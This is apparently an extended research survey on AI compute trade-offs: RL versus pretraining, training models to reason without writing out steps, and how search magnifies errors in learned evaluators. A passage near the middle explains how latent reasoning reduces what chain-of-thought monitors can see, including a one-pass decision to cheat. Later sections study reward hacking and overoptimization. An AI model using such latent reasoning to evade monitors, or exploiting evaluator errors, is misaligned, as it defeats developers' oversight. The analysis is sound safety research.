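Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They pretrained small language models on human chess games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as total compute grew. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning, so the amount of pretraining that a unit of reinforcement learning can replace depends on how much pretraining the model has already had.

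Reinforcement learning raised the models' chance of solving a puzzle in one try, but in the larger models it hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 tries would succeed. It mostly trained these models to do in one try what they could already do by sampling repeatedly. Extra pretraining often did more to raise the chance of success within 16 tries.

### Where the exchange fails

If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model's average success rate across questions doesn't determine how much extra attempts help. A model that scores 10 percent on a benchmark might have a one-in-ten chance on every question, or it might always solve a tenth of the questions and never solve the rest. Ten attempts per question would raise its score to 65 percent in the first case and leave it at 10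 percent in the second. For this reason, Roberts and colleagues model how the success rate varies across questions instead of using the average.

The hardest tasks often resemble the second case. Shen and colleagues left the hardest fifth of their puzzle categories out of their aggregate scores because the models rarely solved those puzzles. Epoch AI says more reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that no amount of run-time compute had made possible, including many long tasks from the evaluation group METR. Villalobos and Atkinson's main estimate likewise excludes tasks that depend on specific facts, since extra sampling doesn't supply a fact the model never learned.

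Search is also a weaker substitute for training when nobody can check the answers. In the programming experiments that Villalobos and Atkinson studied, accuracy kept improving with more samples when automatic tests could check every one. When the system could submit only ten programs, it had to choose them with an imperfect filter, and its accuracy leveled off. Outside programming and formal mathematics, such a filter is often the only check available, and it can favor wrong answers that look right.

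Villalobos and Atkinson expect that few economically important tasks can be checked easily and reliably, but they name hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. These exceptions matter for laws that regulate models by training compute, such as the EU AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if given 10,000 times more compute at run time. Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus make that unlikely for most tasks, but the analysis didn't cover repeated sampling. A training threshold is therefore least reliable for tasks like hacking, where a program can try many times and check whether each attempt worked.

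## Training a model to reason without writing it out

A reasoning model uses much of its run-time compute to write a chain of thought before its answer. Several research groups have tried to train models to reach the same answers without writing one. This would store the reasoning in the network, much as distillation stores a search. The groups' results give some idea of which calculations fit into one forward pass and which need several.

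### Why writing helps

A language model runs one forward pass for each token it generates. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, information moves through a fixed number of layers from first to last, so a calculation with too many dependent steps won't fit in one pass. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit because the model feeds each new token back in at the first layer. A 200-token chain of thought gives the model 200 more passes, each of which can build on the text so far.

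Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on this limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can carry out between two points that people can read. They break the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the longest path. Adding four numbers counts as two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the results. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the depth is at most

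11,322 + 20 · log₂ T,

where T is the length of the text in tokens. That comes to 11,662 at the maximum length. A text 128 times as long adds only 140 steps, so reading more gives the model a lot more parallel work and hardly any more serial work.

The definition also limits the size of the computation, because otherwise a giant table with an answer for every possible input would count as a shallow way to compute anything. Such a table would be fully amortized, with all the work done beforehand. Real networks can store some answers and shortcuts, but not everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite a complexity theory result that supports Millidge's doubt about tree search within a single pass. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow computation of reasonable size can solve certain planning problems in general.

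### Deleting the steps in stages

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) describes stepwise internalization, which starts with a model that writes out its reasoning and removes the written steps a little at a time during training. The model still learns from the steps how to reach the answer, but it can no longer use them as scratch paper when it answers.

Their example is 12 × 34. They write all numbers with the units first, so the model reads 2 1 × 4 3, writes the partial products 8 4 + 0 6 3 (48 + 360), and answers 8 0 4 (408). Training then goes as follows:

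1. Train the model to write the full reasoning and the answer.
2. Delete the first reasoning token from the training examples and fine-tune the model on what remains.
3. Delete the next token, fine-tune again, and continue until no reasoning is left.

Let x be the problem, z₁ to z_m the reasoning tokens and y the answer. After s deletions, the loss is

−log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x).

When s reaches m, this becomes −log P(y | x), which is also the loss for training directly on answers. The two methods therefore finish with the same objective and data, but they begin that last stage from different parameters.

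This kind of training fails easily. Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens per pass through the training data, and training failed to converge when they deleted sixteen. Deleting from the end of the reasoning also worked much worse than deleting from the start. They suspect this is because the network can spread the work of an early step across all the positions of the problem, while a late step has only a few positions left before the answer. In one test with nine-digit numbers, two runs differed only in their random seed, but one learned to multiply and the other didn't.

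The table shows the percentage of correct products from GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model with 12 layers.

| | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of written reasoning (tokens) | 46 | 74 | 148 | 246 |
| Model that writes its reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model trained directly on answers | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Internalized model | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |

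On nine-digit problems, the model trained to reason internally was 11 times faster than the one that wrote out its steps. On eleven-digit problems, it could not drop all of the written steps, but a version that wrote out some of them got over 70 percent right and ran four times as fast as one that wrote them all.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the gains were smaller and less regular.

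| Model | Writes its reasoning | Trained directly on answers | Internalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 17 | 35 |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 74 | 28 | 31 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 68 | 38 | 51 |

Internalization recovered about 60 percent of the accuracy that direct training loses for GPT-2 Small, 43 percent for Mistral, and only 7 percent for Phi-3. Deng and colleagues suggest that models with hundreds of billions of parameters could internalize much harder tasks, but the results for these four models don't show that size alone is enough. Mistral's 51 percent beat the 44 percent that GPT-4 scored when answering directly, but GPT-4 had seen only five examples in its prompt, while Mistral had trained on an enlarged set of 378,000 problems.

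Direct training also does better in other conditions. MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of shorter and longer arithmetic problems, got 95 percent of four-digit products right without writing out steps. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits through another method that mixed easy and hard problems, though that method was designed only for arithmetic.

### What the network learned instead

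*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the smallest network the researchers could find that learns four-digit multiplication by internalization but not by direct training. It has two layers, each with four attention heads, which gather information from other positions in the text. The network got every product right after internalization but less than 1 percent after direct training, although it still got about 81 percent of the individual digits right. A directly trained network with 12 layers did no better.

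The trouble is in the middle of the answer. Number the digits from the units upward, and let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two factors. Digit k of the answer depends on

ĉ_k = (sum of aᵢ · bⱼ over all i + j = k) + (carry from digit k − 1).

For each position k, ĉ_k is the sum of the digit products at that position plus the incoming carry. The output digit is the remainder after dividing ĉ_k by 10, and the quotient is the next carry. For 12 × 34, ĉ₀ is 2 × 4 = 8, ĉ₁ is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and ĉ₂ is 1 × 3 plus a carry of 1, or 4, which gives 408. With four-digit factors, the middle digits combine the most products and depend on a long chain of carries. The directly trained network soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, later learned the third-lowest, and never learned the four in between. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled in a local optimum, where small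 changes to the parameters no longer help.

In the internalized network, each attention head in the first layer gathers one digit from each factor and stores information about their product at the current position. When the network predicts a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer collect the stored products needed to compute that digit. A probe could estimate ĉ_k much more accurately from this network's activity than from the directly trained one's.

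To multiply two numbers, the network forms products of single digits in parallel and combines them by place value, whereas the written steps in its training text multiply the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time and keep a running total. Deleting those steps seems to have led the network to a shallower calculation of the same function. This is possible because most of the operations in multiplication can run in parallel. A task whose steps must follow one another would be much harder to compress, so success at multiplication is little evidence of success on such tasks.

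Bai and colleagues then trained the same small network without any written reasoning, but added a second loss that rewarded it for having ĉ_k available in its second layer. The network reached 99 percent accuracy. Two layers were therefore enough, but the answers alone had been too weak a training signal for the network to find the solution.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of learning multiplication to how the problem is laid out. It reports that when the digits are arranged to suit the calculation, a network with 321 parameters learns a rule that works for numbers of any length. The chess networks had a similar difficulty when they read the board as a line of text. In both accounts multiplication is easy in the right representation, but they differ on whether to change the input or the training. A general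 language model usually has to take its input as text, which makes the input harder to change.

### Combining separate facts

Multiplication uses one procedure, which a model can practice on hundreds of thousands of examples. Many questions instead require combining facts that the model learned separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that each required two of them. For example, a model might learn that a fictional person works for a company, separately learn where that company is based, and then be asked where the person's employer is based.

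Testing models on invented facts ensures that they haven't memorized the combined answer. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. So a model can do some two-step reasoning internally, but storing both facts in its parameters isn't enough. A model that writes down the first fact can use it from the text when retrieving the second.

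### Reasoning in hidden states

Some methods remove the words but keep the extra passes. Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, does this by changing what goes back into the network. Normally a model turns the output of its last layer, a long list of numbers called the hidden state, into one chosen token, and the next pass starts from that token. In Coconut's latent mode, the hidden state itself becomes the next input. Hao and colleagues call each such state a continuous thought. If latent mode starts after token i, the inputs are

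e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …,

where e(x) is the usual input for a token and h is a hidden state. With n continuous thoughts, the model needs n + 1 passes before it can begin its answer.

Training follows the stages of Deng and colleagues. At stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k steps of the written reasoning, and the loss covers only the remaining text. This trains each thought only to help predict what follows, so it need not encode the sentence it replaced. Hao and colleagues say their approach could be combined with other ways of building in reasoning, including a 2024 method by Yu and colleagues for distilling data from complex reasoning algorithms. Distillation of tree search, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) survey in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, follows the same principle.

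Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with GPT-2 on logic problems in which the model must find a path of up to six steps through a list of linked concepts. A model that wrote its reasoning often invented links or reached the wrong concept. Coconut's accuracy improved as they replaced more of the written steps with continuous thoughts. They examined the thoughts by making the model switch to words partway through, and found that a thought could keep several next steps open at once. They describe the process as breadth-first search, with an implicit value function that eliminates bad paths.

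If that description is right, Coconut runs something like explicit optimization inside its hidden states. But switching to words mainly shows which options are still open. It is weaker evidence about how the network eliminates the others, which it could do by learned pattern matching. Coconut also differs from the learned update rules used in amortized inference because those rules receive the gradient of a known objective at every step, while Coconut receives no score as it runs.

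Later methods mostly change how training guides the latent steps. CODI (2025) trains the model both to give the right answer and to match the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its reasoning. *SIM-CoT* (2025) supervises each latent step instead of relying on the final answer, and reports more stable training. The evidence still comes from small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, compares Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

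### What current models solve without writing

Commercial models can also answer without written reasoning, although nobody outside the companies knows how much they are trained to do so. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with reasoning switched off and ten solved examples in the prompt. Each model was given 1,000 four-digit multiplication problems and 1,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models.

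| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 99.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 77.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | 31.5 |

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on nested arithmetic than on multiplication. Depth may be part of the reason, since each nested operation needs the result of the one inside it. GPT-5.5 is the exception, and based on its score, it can probably handle five to seven dependent operations in very few passes.

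Models have clearly become better at reasoning without writing out the steps. In tests by Deng and colleagues, published in 2024, GPT-4 got 4 percent of four-digit products right when it answered directly, and GPT-3.5 got 2 percent. The lowest score in the 2026 comparison is 31.5 percent. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the score on nested arithmetic rose from 23 to almost 100 percent. These figures can't be used to estimate a rate of improvement, because the prompts differ and the top scores are already near the maximum.

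The individual scores are also uncertain. Baherwani and colleagues usually kept a model from reasoning in text by writing the start of its answer for it. OpenAI's and Claude Opus 4.6's interfaces don't allow this, so those results may carry selection effects. Scores also depend on who runs the model. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3 percent on multiplication through a commercial service and 90.6 percent when the researchers ran it themselves. They therefore warn against using their scores to rank models.

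Some models do better if meaningless text comes before the answer. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.8 to 81.8 percent on multiplication and from 45.8 to 57.0 percent on nested arithmetic when the numbers from 1 to 100 were inserted after each question. Ryan Greenblatt reported in 2025 that recent models benefit from such filler, or from a repetition of the question, with no special training. Older models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler in tests cited by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*.

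Filler gives the network more positions at which to calculate in parallel, but that may not fully explain why it helps. In one test on the open model Qwen3-235B, the gain remained when researchers prevented the filler positions from drawing on the question. Part of the gain must therefore come from something other than work on the problem, such as a change in how the model distributes its attention.

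### Skill or concealment

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), the forerunner of stepwise internalization, compares internalizing reasoning to how people who understand a concept well skip the reasoning and go straight to the conclusion. For example, a child who has learned the multiplication tables no longer adds up sevens to find 6 × 7. On this view, internalization is ordinary learning. It seems harmless for tasks like multiplication because anyone can check the product.

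A model trained to reason without writing out its steps becomes less accurate when the chain of dependent steps gets long, as in eleven-digit multiplication and most word problems. There is also little evidence that the stored skill carries over to longer problems. Deng and colleagues trained and tested on each length separately, so their results show that a network can store nine-digit multiplication but not whether the same network could multiply ten-digit numbers. Written reasoning doesn't guarantee transfer either. GPT-4 got only 3 percent of seven-digit products right when it wrote out its steps.

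The third loss is the written record of the reasoning, which matters more for AI safety. Developers can monitor a model's chain of thought for signs that it intends to cheat or deceive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that this works best when the model has to write to solve hard tasks. Training a model to do more of a task in one pass makes it depend less on writing, and continuous thoughts reduce that dependence further because they extend the calculation without producing text. Judging by the number of passes, ten continuous thoughts would let a model run a chain of operations roughly eleven times as long as in a single pass, with no text for developers to read.

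Baherwani and colleagues expect developers to train models to reason without writing it out, because shorter outputs cost less to serve and competitors can't distill reasoning that never appears in the text. But the gain they found from filler was small compared with the gain from written reasoning on the same problems, and their tasks were artificial.

How much monitoring loses depends partly on how well the text reflects the model's reasoning now. Baherwani and colleagues cite 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues in which researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity long before its written reasoning revealed it. Such a record is already incomplete, but it probably remains informative for long projects, which need far more dependent steps than one pass allows. A decision to cheat on a test, however, might take few enough steps to fit in one pass, even if the rest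 of the project couldn't.

A model can be interpretable even if it doesn't write out its reasoning in ordinary text. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that generates text by repeatedly refining a draft, passes intermediate states from one refinement to the next. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding standard Gemma model if people can't interpret those states, but only 1.1 times if they can.

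## How search magnifies errors in a learned evaluator

Search at run time picks the candidate with the highest score, so its answer depends on whatever assigns the scores. Outside board games and other tasks with exact rules, that is usually a learned evaluator, which makes mistakes. A candidate can get the top score because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. The more candidates a search compares, the more likely it is to find one that the evaluator badly overrates.

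### The winner's score overstates its quality

Let V be a candidate's true quality, Z the evaluator's error, and S = V + Z the score. Suppose that V and Z are independent and that each follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77, so the best of 16 candidates has an average score of

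1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.50.

V and Z contribute to the sum in the same way, so if we know only that S = s, the expected value of each is s/2. Because the search selects on the score alone, the winner's expected quality is half of 2.50, or 1.25, and the other 1.25 is error. A random pick would be worth 0, so the search helped, but it produced only half the gain that the scores indicate. A perfect evaluator would have found a candidate worth 1.77.

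Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if quality has variance σ² and normal error has variance τ², both with mean 0, the expected quality of a candidate with score s is s · σ²/(σ² + τ²). Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

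With normal errors, drawing more candidates never hurts, because the winner's expected quality keeps rising along with its score. Scores can look normal in practice. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) found that the upper tail of reward-model scores in samples of 5,000 responses closely followed a normal curve, even where the rest of the distribution was lopsided. They use this to predict the top score among N candidates from a much smaller sample. Their method doesn't predict the winner's quality, because we can't tell how much of S is V just from knowing that S follows a normal curve.

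### When a few errors are very large

Now suppose an evaluator is exactly right on 999 outputs in 1,000. On the rest, a flaw adds a bonus to the score that varies widely and is always far larger than any difference in quality. If a sample of n outputs contains any that trigger the flaw, search picks the one with the largest bonus, and its average quality is 0. The expected quality of the selected output is therefore 0.999ⁿ times the average of the largest of n standard normal draws.

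| Candidates (n) | True quality of the winner, normal errors | True quality of the winner, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The evaluator with rare large errors is much more accurate on typical outputs and gives better results for small n, but by n = 10,000 the whole gain from searching has disappeared.

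In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model optimization as keeping only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold t, and assume that the score's error is independent of the output's quality. They prove that if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected quality of the kept outputs returns to its average before selection as t grows. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality grows without limit.

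The tail of the error therefore matters more than its typical size. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked approximately normal, although the larger model's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, since they could observe only the scores and had to infer the errors. They also think real errors probably depend on quality, whereas their light-tail result assumes the two are independent.

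### Deeper search and worse moves

Researchers working on game-playing programs encountered this problem decades before reward models existed. Starting with his 1979 dissertation, Dana Nau proved that for a large class of game trees, searching deeper makes the choice of move increasingly random, an effect he called pathology.

Suppose every position is won or lost for the player to move, each offers 30 moves, and a won position has exactly one winning move. The evaluator misclassifies each position with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Without search, it classifies won positions as won 90 percent of the time and lost positions as won 10 percent of the time.

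Now suppose the program searches two moves deep and applies the evaluator there. If a move wins, all 30 of the opponent's replies lead to positions that are won for the player. The move looks like a winner only if the evaluator gets all 30 right, which happens with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If a move loses, it looks like a winner only if the evaluator misjudges the one refutation and gets the other 29 replies right, which happens about 0.5 percent of the time. With 30 moves to choose from, a won position now looks won 16 percent of the time and a lost one 13 percent, so two moves of search have removed almost all of the evaluator's information about which positions are won.

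Chess programs nevertheless improve with depth. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarizes a 2010 explanation by Nau and colleagues. Pathology is worst when positions offer many moves, neighboring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluator can return only a few distinct values. The example has all of these features. In chess, positions that are good for White usually lead to others that are too, so errors in judging single positions matter less. Nau and colleagues still found pathology in some parts of chess and in some variants of the board game Kalah.

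Researchers later found a similar problem in machine translation. Translation systems build a sentence word by word with beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial sentences at each step. In 2017, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles found that widening the beam improved translations up to a point and then made them worse. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne ran an exact search for the most probable output and found that, for more than half of their test sentences, it was an empty translation. Narrow beams had produced better translations because they failed to find bad outputs that the model rated as more probable.

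### One evaluator, two optimizers

Gao and colleagues measured this effect for both explicit and amortized optimization. Human judgments are too expensive to collect in the quantities needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, to label pairs of answers in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n (explicit) or reinforcement learning (amortized), and scored the results with the gold model.

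One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest. The tornado answer had a proxy score of 0.90, compared with 0.23 for "A sponge", but its gold score was −0.34, compared with 0.48. The trend for a single question isn't smooth, and the answer the proxy scored highest among 30,000 had a gold score of 0.55. Averaged over many questions, the gold score first rises and then falls as the number of answers grows.

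Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one. The gold score R, measured from the initial policy's average, fits these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are positive and differ between the methods and between proxies. Setting the derivative to zero gives each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
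|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance at which the gain peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000, so its fit beyond n = 1,000 is a prediction.

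The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d. Its slope exceeds α, and Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary noise of the kind in the derivation above, which reduces the gain in the true score without reversing it. They attribute the β term, which makes the true score fall, mostly to proxies failing on answers unlike their training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after it has stopped helping. Larger proxies had smaller β.

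Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overshoot. The two methods look much more alike when we measure optimization by proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a wider gap between proxy and gold at first, but then peaked at a higher gold score.

The comparison can't settle which method is safer. Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare methods, because a policy can move a long way from its starting point in directions that affect neither score. The curves also leave out run-time compute. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, so each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7, and a divergence of 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per answer. Few developers would draw that many. Reinforcement learning reaches a large divergence during training, and the finished policy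 then needs only one sample to give an overoptimized answer. So reinforcement learning may overoptimize more often in practice, even though it does so at a larger divergence than best-of-n.

The curves also come from experiments with one training algorithm and a gold standard that was itself a model. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

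Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, with M comparisons and a divergence limit of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 25 percent. Experiments on the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The formula, with a fitted constant added, explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation. It worked about equally well for best-of-n and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights sampled answers by their proxy scores, so the amount of data seems to limit both methods in the same way. Since the idealized version trains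 no network, it doesn't test how a real policy would use its divergence.

### Imperfect verifiers since 2025

Recent experiments replace the gold model with tasks that have known answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran best-of-n with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a learned reward model. On GSM8K's word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent, far below what a few samples would have achieved.

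*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robot policies that sample several actions and use learned scores for safety and task success to choose one. As the number of candidates grew, the policies increasingly chose actions whose scores were too high.

Running tests is a better way to verify a program than using a reward model, but a wrong program can still pass an incomplete set of tests. Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p, and is wrong but passes with probability q. If the system samples until something passes, the result is correct with probability p/(p + q), however many attempts that takes. Easy problems, with high p, pass early. The remaining problems have low p, so later passes are more likely to be false positives.

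*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) considers the case where a wrong program does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good. A passing program is then worth returning only if p is more than ten times q. For almost all the models it analyzes, the best number of samples was zero.

Mathematics benchmarks usually check only the final answer, so they accept solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic grading with manual grading and finds a gap at every number of candidates. The share of these false positives rises with the difficulty of the benchmark. Gains from search on such benchmarks therefore partly measure how well a system finds answers that look acceptable.

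Checking candidates more carefully helps, and *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports the largest gains when a system increases both the number of candidates and the amount of verification. Increasing both multiplies the computation, because every new candidate needs many checks.

Reinforcement learning on imperfect rewards builds their errors into the policy. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward earned by a model with 2 billion parameters rose steadily during training while its score on a more reliable measure fell, and the rate of reward hacking reached 42.6 percent. When the reward checked only the format of answers to questions about charts, the reward rose 4.7-fold and accuracy rose 1.1-fold. A developer who finds such errors in best-of-n can lower n or replace the evaluator straight away, but a trained policy needs more training to correct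 them.

### Limiting the search

The cheapest remedy is to search less. In the example with rare large errors, the best n lies between 100 and 200. Finding it in practice requires some measure of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues rank outputs by proxy score, so that u runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The winner of best-of-n has the density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so if r(u) is the true quality at rank u, the best n satisfies

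∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, over u from 0 to 1.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation using a sample of outputs with known true quality, which might come from a stronger model too expensive to run on every query. Their theorem states that the winner's true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the solution easy to find. The theorem can't hold for every r. If r(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰/2, the winner's average quality is

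n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(2(n + 100)).

This rises to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.31 near n = 50, then climbs back toward 0.5. Developers should therefore check the whole range of n they might use.

Another option is soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. In a test where the proxy misjudged only the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses, Khalaf and colleagues found that a well-tuned version achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. For robots, with 75 candidates, the benefit was modest, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success.

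Limiting search also loses gains when the evaluator is good. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) tests a rule for stopping early. The rule beat standard best-of-n with much less computation on datasets where extra candidates eventually reduced accuracy. Where accuracy kept rising, it saved computation but didn't improve accuracy.

### Penalizing distance from the base model

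Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for divergence from the initial policy, on the assumption that the evaluator is reliable near its training data. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping, because the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests that the limit on divergence should grow with log M, since a smaller limit wastes some of the preference data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

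A penalty on divergence from the base model can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that behaves like the base model except that, with probability c/t, it gives an output that scores above t. This raises the average score by about c, and the divergence approaches zero as t grows because outputs with extreme scores are not very rare under the base model. The average score can therefore become arbitrarily high while true quality stays the same, though training may not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues recommend using a bounded or light-tailed reward to protect against this. Bounding the score with an order-preserving function doesn't help with best-of-n, because best-of-n depends only on how the candidates are ranked.

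A distance penalty also penalizes unusual answers regardless of their quality. Yu and colleagues object that this rejects answers that are unusual because they are better, which wastes much of the benefit of search.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Averaging several evaluators reduces the errors that they don't share. In the normal example, averaging four evaluators with independent errors cuts the error variance to 1/4 and raises the true quality of the best of 16 from 1.25 to 1.58. If any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four gives only 1.39, and averaging an unlimited number would give 1.44. Each evaluator also adds a scoring pass for every candidate. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, partly because the members make similar errors.

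A pessimistic score is the evaluator's score minus an estimate of its uncertainty. Marino and colleagues, for example, lowered their value estimates by 2.5 standard deviations. Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a small network that learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on ordinary responses. The network's prediction error is larger on unusual responses, and the search subtracts a multiple of this error from the score. This method takes two extra forward passes per candidate, which can run in parallel with the scoring, and requires choosing the size of the penalty.

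With 512 candidates, the pessimistic score raised accuracy from 71.5 to 81.1 percent on GSM8K and from 1.7 to 11.0 percent on BigBench-Hard. On BigBench-Hard, however, ignoring the reward model and picking the response with the smallest prediction error gave 22.1 percent. The reward model's scores were so harmful on this harder benchmark that favoring typical answers worked better, though that won't help when the best answer is unusual.

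### Grounding in real outcomes

The remaining remedy is to check scores against something the evaluator didn't produce. Abramson (2013, first presented in 1985) compared two evaluators in the same game program in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*. Deeper search made play worse when the evaluator recognized wins only at the bottom of the game tree, but this pathology disappeared when it recognized wins at various levels. AlphaZero benefits in a similar way from training its value estimates on the results of finished games.

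For language models, the nearest equivalent is to collect new human judgments as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Four rounds therefore add about 1.39 · βd. This estimate assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up. It must fail for large k, because otherwise the score would grow without limit. The new labels don't change the α term, so the loss from ordinary noise remains. Each round of labeling takes time and money, and people can misjudge the same answers that the model scored wrongly.

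## How the two fail when conditions change

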